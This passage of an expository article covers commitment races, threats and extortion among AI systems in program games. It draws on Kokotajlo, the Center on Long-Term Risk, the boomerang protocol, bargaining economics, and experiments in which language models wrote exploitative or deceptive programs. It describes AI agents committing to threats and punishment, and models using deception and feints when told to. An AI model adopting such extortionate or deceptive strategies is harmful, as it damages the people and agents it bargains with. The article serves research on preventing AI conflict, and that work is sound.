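When only one side's code is readable, that side can commit first and leave the other to respond. In a program game, the two owners submit their programs at the same time, and each program then reads the other. Neither owner sees the other's program before choosing their own, so the outcome depends on what each owner expects the other to submit.

Suppose the threatener's owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the target will concede. RANDOM_THREATENER then earns 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.4 on average, so the owner submits it. The target's owner thinks there is a 50% chance of meeting an unselective threatener and a 30% chance of meeting one that threatens every program except REFUSER. REFUSER would lose 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, while any other program would lose at least 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so this owner submits REFUSER. Both owners have chosen well given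 their beliefs, but the resulting payoffs are (−2.5, −5).

### Two programs that insist

DiGiovanni and colleagues use their meeting example to show how this happens. Owner 1 prefers slot 1 and owner 2 prefers slot 2. Each gets 3 in the preferred slot, 1 in the other's, and nothing if their assistants choose different slots. Owner 1 considers two programs:

```
INSIST(other_code):
    return "slot 1"

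YIELD(other_code):
    if other_code equals "always slot 2": return "slot 2"
    otherwise: return "slot 1"
```

Owner 2 considers the mirror images of these, which favour slot 2.

| | Owner 2 insists | Owner 2 yields to insisters |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Owner 1 yields to insisters** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two yielding programs also fail to meet. Each gives way only to a program that always insists, and neither finds one.

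Owner 1 can get 3 only by insisting against a program that yields. Against anything other than INSIST, owner 2's program picks slot 2 whether or not it would yield to INSIST, so owner 1 can get at most 1, for instance by always choosing slot 2. Insisting is therefore better if the chance x that owner 2's program yields satisfies 3x > 1, or x > 1/3. An owner might expect this because, as DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, a yielding program gets its favourite slot against programs that give way and avoids a clash with programs that never do. If both owners find this plausible, both insist and they fail to meet, even though their programs can read each other's code, because INSIST ignores what it reads.

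Most research on program games studies equilibria, which leaves out failures of this kind. (Renegotiation would let both assistants fall back on the third slot.)

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes a similar failure in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand during that time, they are stuck with claims that add up to 120% of it.

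Suppose that incompatible demands leave both AIs with nothing, that an AI which sees the other's commitment in time settles for 40% and leaves the other 60%, and that two uncommitted AIs split evenly. Let b be the chance that the other AI commits before it can see what this one has done. Committing then yields 60(1 − b)% on average and waiting yields 40b + 50(1 − b)%, so committing is better if b is below 20%. Faster verification lowers b, which makes an accidental clash less likely but also makes committing more attractive.

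As a precaution, an AI could include a clause that drops its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. The Center doubts that this would be enough. If the other AI reads the clause, it can demand as much as it likes and wait for the first to back down, so each may prefer to leave the clause out.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may rush to bind themselves before they have thought enough about which commitments to make. His argument concerns "consequentialists", narrowly defined as agents that look only at the expected results of their actions and don't care whether someone arranged their situation to exploit them. Such an agent threatens anyone who might give in. It also gives in to any credible threat, unless it has a reputation to protect. Two such agents each want to commit first, like drivers in a game of Chicken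 who race to throw out their steering wheels.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean committing before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace while making its own decisions, and it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that works out what its opponent will probably commit to is therefore already in the weaker position, even if the opponent hasn't yet acted. The agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, when it knows little.

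The demand game contains such a race. The threatener wants to commit to punishing before it learns that the target refuses, and the target wants to commit to refusing before it learns of the threat. The payoffs are (4, −4) if only the threatener succeeds, (0, 0) if only the target does, and (−2.5, −5) if both do.

Commitments to resist bullying can also lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands. One judges reasonableness by Nash's bargaining theory and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet many years later.

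In a constructed example, two farmers must agree on how to divide ten litres of water, or neither gets any. The first can use all ten, and the second can use only four. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives the first farmer 6 litres and the second 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each farmer the same fraction of what he can use, which comes to 7.14 litres for the first and 2.86 for the second. If each farmer commits to the standard that favours him, they demand 11.14 litres in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

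One objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that an AI can make a drastic commitment simply by changing its code, that others may find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

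### Choosing a policy before learning anything

One proposed solution is for an agent to use its initial beliefs to choose a policy covering everything it might later learn, and then follow that policy. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*. In their standard example, if a fair coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid him after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Someone who submits REFUSER reasons the same way, accepting a worse result after a threat in return for fewer threats.

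Defenders of this approach say that a threatener gains nothing by committing early, because an updateless agent that discovers the commitment late can still respond as it would have wanted to in advance. For example, a responder that accepts unfair offers only some of the time can make them unprofitable, however early the proposer commits to them. On this view, races to commit occur only between agents that give way to anyone who seems committed.

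Critics reply that the agent must still choose its policy from its initial beliefs, which may be wrong. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 5. Suppose a driver waits to see what the other does and then picks the best response. He never crashes, but opponents who know his policy go straight, so he gets −1. If he commits to going straight instead, he gets 5 from opponents who then swerve and −100 from those who have made the same commitment. With a share d of opponents who swerve, committing is better if

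5d − 100(1 − d) > −1, or equivalently d > 99/105 = 94.3%.

If two drivers are each 95% sure that the other will swerve, both commit and they crash. Each chose the best policy given his initial beliefs. In the meeting example, a failure is much less harmful, and insisting was worthwhile at just over 33% confidence.

The critics conclude that agents face a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent that adjusts to its opponent can avoid a fight, but the opponent can take advantage of this. Never adjusting prevents such manipulation but risks a fight with another agent that also never adjusts. An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned, and the opponent could take advantage of it just as before.

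Defenders object that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information, when they can learn whatever they like. The critics accept this but reply that an updateless agent still has to decide in advance whether its *actions* should depend on a given piece of information, and that no rule settles this for all initial beliefs. Agents with different beliefs will therefore choose different policies, some of which will be incompatible.

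A compromise is to let the agent's actions depend on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. The agent is then never worse off for thinking carefully. However, it gives up some bargaining power against opponents who committed without doing the calculations, and it cannot make them follow the same rule.

People also disagree about whether greater intelligence would help. More intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain an advantage over each other. Critics compare the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which does not get easier as one improves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in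 the argument. The remaining, much weaker claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method might stop the overlap from turning into a disaster.

Optimists point out that kidnapping for ransom is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative. An agent that expects to meet many resisters also has less reason to commit to threats. But this only protects resisters from threateners that considered the possibility of resistance before committing. A threatener that committed believing that everyone gives in will still punish those who resist.

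### Delaying when commitments bind

The *boomerang protocol* is a proposal to change how commitments take effect. It needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives and enforces it later. Its basic rules are as follows.

- Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it until the period ends.
- Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards.
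- A decision can depend on another player's decision only if that player's commitment becomes final earlier.

The seal is a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the decision that lets everyone check it later without revealing it now. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. A player who tried to intimidate an opponent by revealing the decision would therefore let the opponent cancel it.

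In a worked example, Alice and Bob play Chicken. Each loses 100 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. After one second, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash, but here both commitments are tentative for a minute. Alice's becomes final first, so she can't make her decision depend on Bob's, but he can seal the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob withdraws his. She gains 10 and he loses 20.

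Under a further rule, an earlier player can make a decision that depends on a later player's, if the later player allows it. Bob can then offer that, if Alice stops her car, he will stop too, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. If she accepts, she gets 11 and he gets −1, which is better for both.

The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, so players race to commit at the start. In the demand game, it would make punished refusals less likely but would not prevent extortion. A threatener who registers first can expect 4 from a target that adjusts, while a target that registers its refusal first can expect to keep its 0. A target that registers late also has little incentive to concede. At p = 0.5, it loses only 1 more by refusing an established threat than by conceding, and it may accept that loss to build a reputation.

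Reputation is a problem in Chicken as well, since Bob might go straight despite being late so that future opponents fear him. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also destroy good reputations. A player could get around the seal by publicly announcing a decision and paying a trusted agent to submit it without revealing the secret that opens it. Players can also make binding commitments outside the system, which the proposal describes as the hardest problem. To make outside commitments unattractive, the system would need enough users or large enough penalties for going elsewhere.

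### When economists predict conflict

Economists have studied two-sided commitment since Schelling argued that it can lead to deadlock. In *On the Limits of Disagreement*, Dutta (2010) studies a model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982. In the model, two bargainers simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment and, if so, what to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each privately learns what it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If both decide they would lose too much, they fail to agree even though an agreement would benefit both.

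In a later model, bargainers can make binding commitments at a small cost. If commitments never fail, removing the strategies that a rational player would not use leaves three outcomes. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third conflict is highly probable. If each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q, the one remaining outcome is that both sides attempt to commit and end in conflict with probability q².

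A chance of failure makes both sides try to commit. Suppose, for example, that they are dividing 10, they split evenly if neither is committed, and q is 0.5. The first side tries to commit to taking everything. If the second side doesn't try, it gets 5 when the first side's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, an average of 2.5. If the second side also tries, it still gets nothing when the first side succeeds, but it gets 10 or 5 with equal chances when the first side fails, which raises its average to 3.75. Both sides therefore try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and waste the whole 10. If the first side were certain to succeed, the second could gain nothing by trying and would save itself the effort.

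A submitted program resembles a commitment that never fails. In the demand game, the two one-sided outcomes correspond to (4, −4) and (0, 0). If owners can sometimes withdraw their programs, the game is closer to the version in which commitments can fail, and each side has a reason to try to commit even when it expects the other to try too.

Other assumptions change the prediction.

| Assumption about commitment | When the model predicts conflict |
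|---|---|
| Each side privately learns its cost of backing down after making a demand | When both costs turn out to be too high |
| Committing has a small cost and always succeeds | With high probability in one of the three outcomes |
| Committing has a small cost and succeeds with probability q | With probability q² |
| Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum | Possible, even if both sides face the same uncertain cost |
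| One side sees the other's claim imperfectly | Some chance of conflict, which grows as observation gets worse |

In some models, the penalty for backing down also depends on how much a bargainer gives up. A greedy demand then hurts the bargainer who makes it, because an opponent left with so little has little to lose by holding out. The opponent can back down more easily when the demand is modest.

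Research on imperfect observation is the most relevant to readable code. When both sides make claims, a bargainer benefits from having its own claims seen clearly and from seeing the opponent's claims poorly. This agrees with the one-sided cases in the demand game, where a committed player benefits from being read.

### Which programs would spread

In a large population, owners may copy programs that have done well instead of predicting what others will submit. Unselective threats at p = 0.5 aren't worth making while fewer than 38.5% of targets concede, so owners gradually abandon them. Once the threats have gone, conceding and refusing programs do equally well, so conceding programs can become more common by chance. If they become common enough, threats are worth making again.

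Occasional threats make this worse. Let x be the share of targets that concede to everyone, with the rest refusing, and let T be the share of threateners that threaten everyone, with the rest making no threats. A conceding program loses 4T on average and a refusing one loses 5T. A threat earns 6.5x − 2.5 on average. In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which programs spread in proportion to their advantage over the average, the two shares change at the rates

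x′ = x(1 − x)T,

T′ = T(1 − T)(6.5x − 2.5).

Since x′ is never negative, conceding never becomes less common. Suppose 20% of targets concede and 10% of threateners start making threats. The threats die out, but by then about 21.5% of targets concede. Another wave of threats from 10% of threateners would raise that share again. After five such waves, it is about 32%. During the sixth, it passes 38.5%, the threats spread, and the population moves towards a state where every threatener threatens and every target concedes. A single wave starting with more than 44% of threateners would have the same effect.

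Selective threateners, by contrast, favor refusal, because they exploit only conceding programs. If selective threateners have share S and unselective ones share T, a conceding program loses 4(S + T) and a refusing one loses 5T, so refusal spreads when S is more than a quarter of T. But the discriminating target also escapes selective threats, and it loses less than the refuser to unselective ones, so it can replace refusers and make unselective threats profitable again.

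Random experimentation can preserve refusal as well as erode it. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied learning in the ultimatum game when players keep making mistakes. They argue that the game's payoffs make responders likely to err more often than proposers. Learning can then settle on equilibria in which responders reject offers they would do better to accept. In the demand game, targets lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly while threats are rare, so whether refusal survives may depend on the mix of new programs that owners try. A steady supply of new target programs can keep threats unprofitable if fewer than 38.5% of them concede. If more do, the population drifts towards extortion.

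Stubbornness fares better in Ellingsen's (1997) *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, where bargainers can recognise each other's strategies. "Obstinate" bargainers make the same demand whatever the opponent does, while "sophisticated" ones adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. If the environment is noisy enough, sophisticated bargainers survive too. In his 1995 working paper of the same title, Ellingsen warns that their flexibility attracts greed, which leads to some conflict.

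Ellingsen's bargainers have something to divide whenever they meet, so every meeting tests how firmly they insist on their share, whereas a policy of refusing threats is tested only when someone makes one. His result therefore doesn't show that refusers would survive in the demand game, but it suggests that uncertain payoffs would favour more flexible programs and the threateners who exploit them.

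### Language models as the programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner observed which programs language models write when they can read each other's code. They first tested whether models can understand such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate throughout ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that use random numbers, which suggests that they might also find a threat with a stated probability harder to assess than a certain one. Newer models may do better.

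The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains a point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one. Each match had ten stages. At each stage the models wrote new programs, which then played ten rounds. From the second stage on, the models could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

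They gave the model one of three aims, and another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies that emerged.

| Instruction | Typical strategies |
|---|---|
| Maximize payoff without deceiving or exploiting | Defences against the opponent's program, some imitation of it |
| Maximize payoff, using deception where it helps | Most attempts at exploitation, and nearly all the feints |
| Maximize payoff | A mixture of exploitation and defence |

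The deceptive type didn't do much better than its opponents. All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, which was exploited only moderately. The programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first stage, when the models could respond to the record of play instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the models settled on variants of "do what the opponent did last", but in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex.

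Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population that began with equal numbers of each type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that simple reciprocal strategies helped the cooperative type in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because such strategies are much easier to write than a good program for the Coin Game.

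These experiments don't show what models would do in the demand game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes an opponent by defecting gets more in that round than by cooperating, whereas a threatener in the demand game loses 5 by punishing a refusal. The models could also replace their programs after every stage, so a bad commitment lasted only ten rounds, and they learned about their opponents between stages. A direct test of threats would have models write threatener and target programs that they could not later change, and would vary whether they could read each other's code before submitting their own.

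The Center on Long-Term Risk plans experiments closer to this. Its agenda proposes testing whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in conversations and then in negotiations where models delegate to other agents. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much current models' behaviour will reveal about later models.
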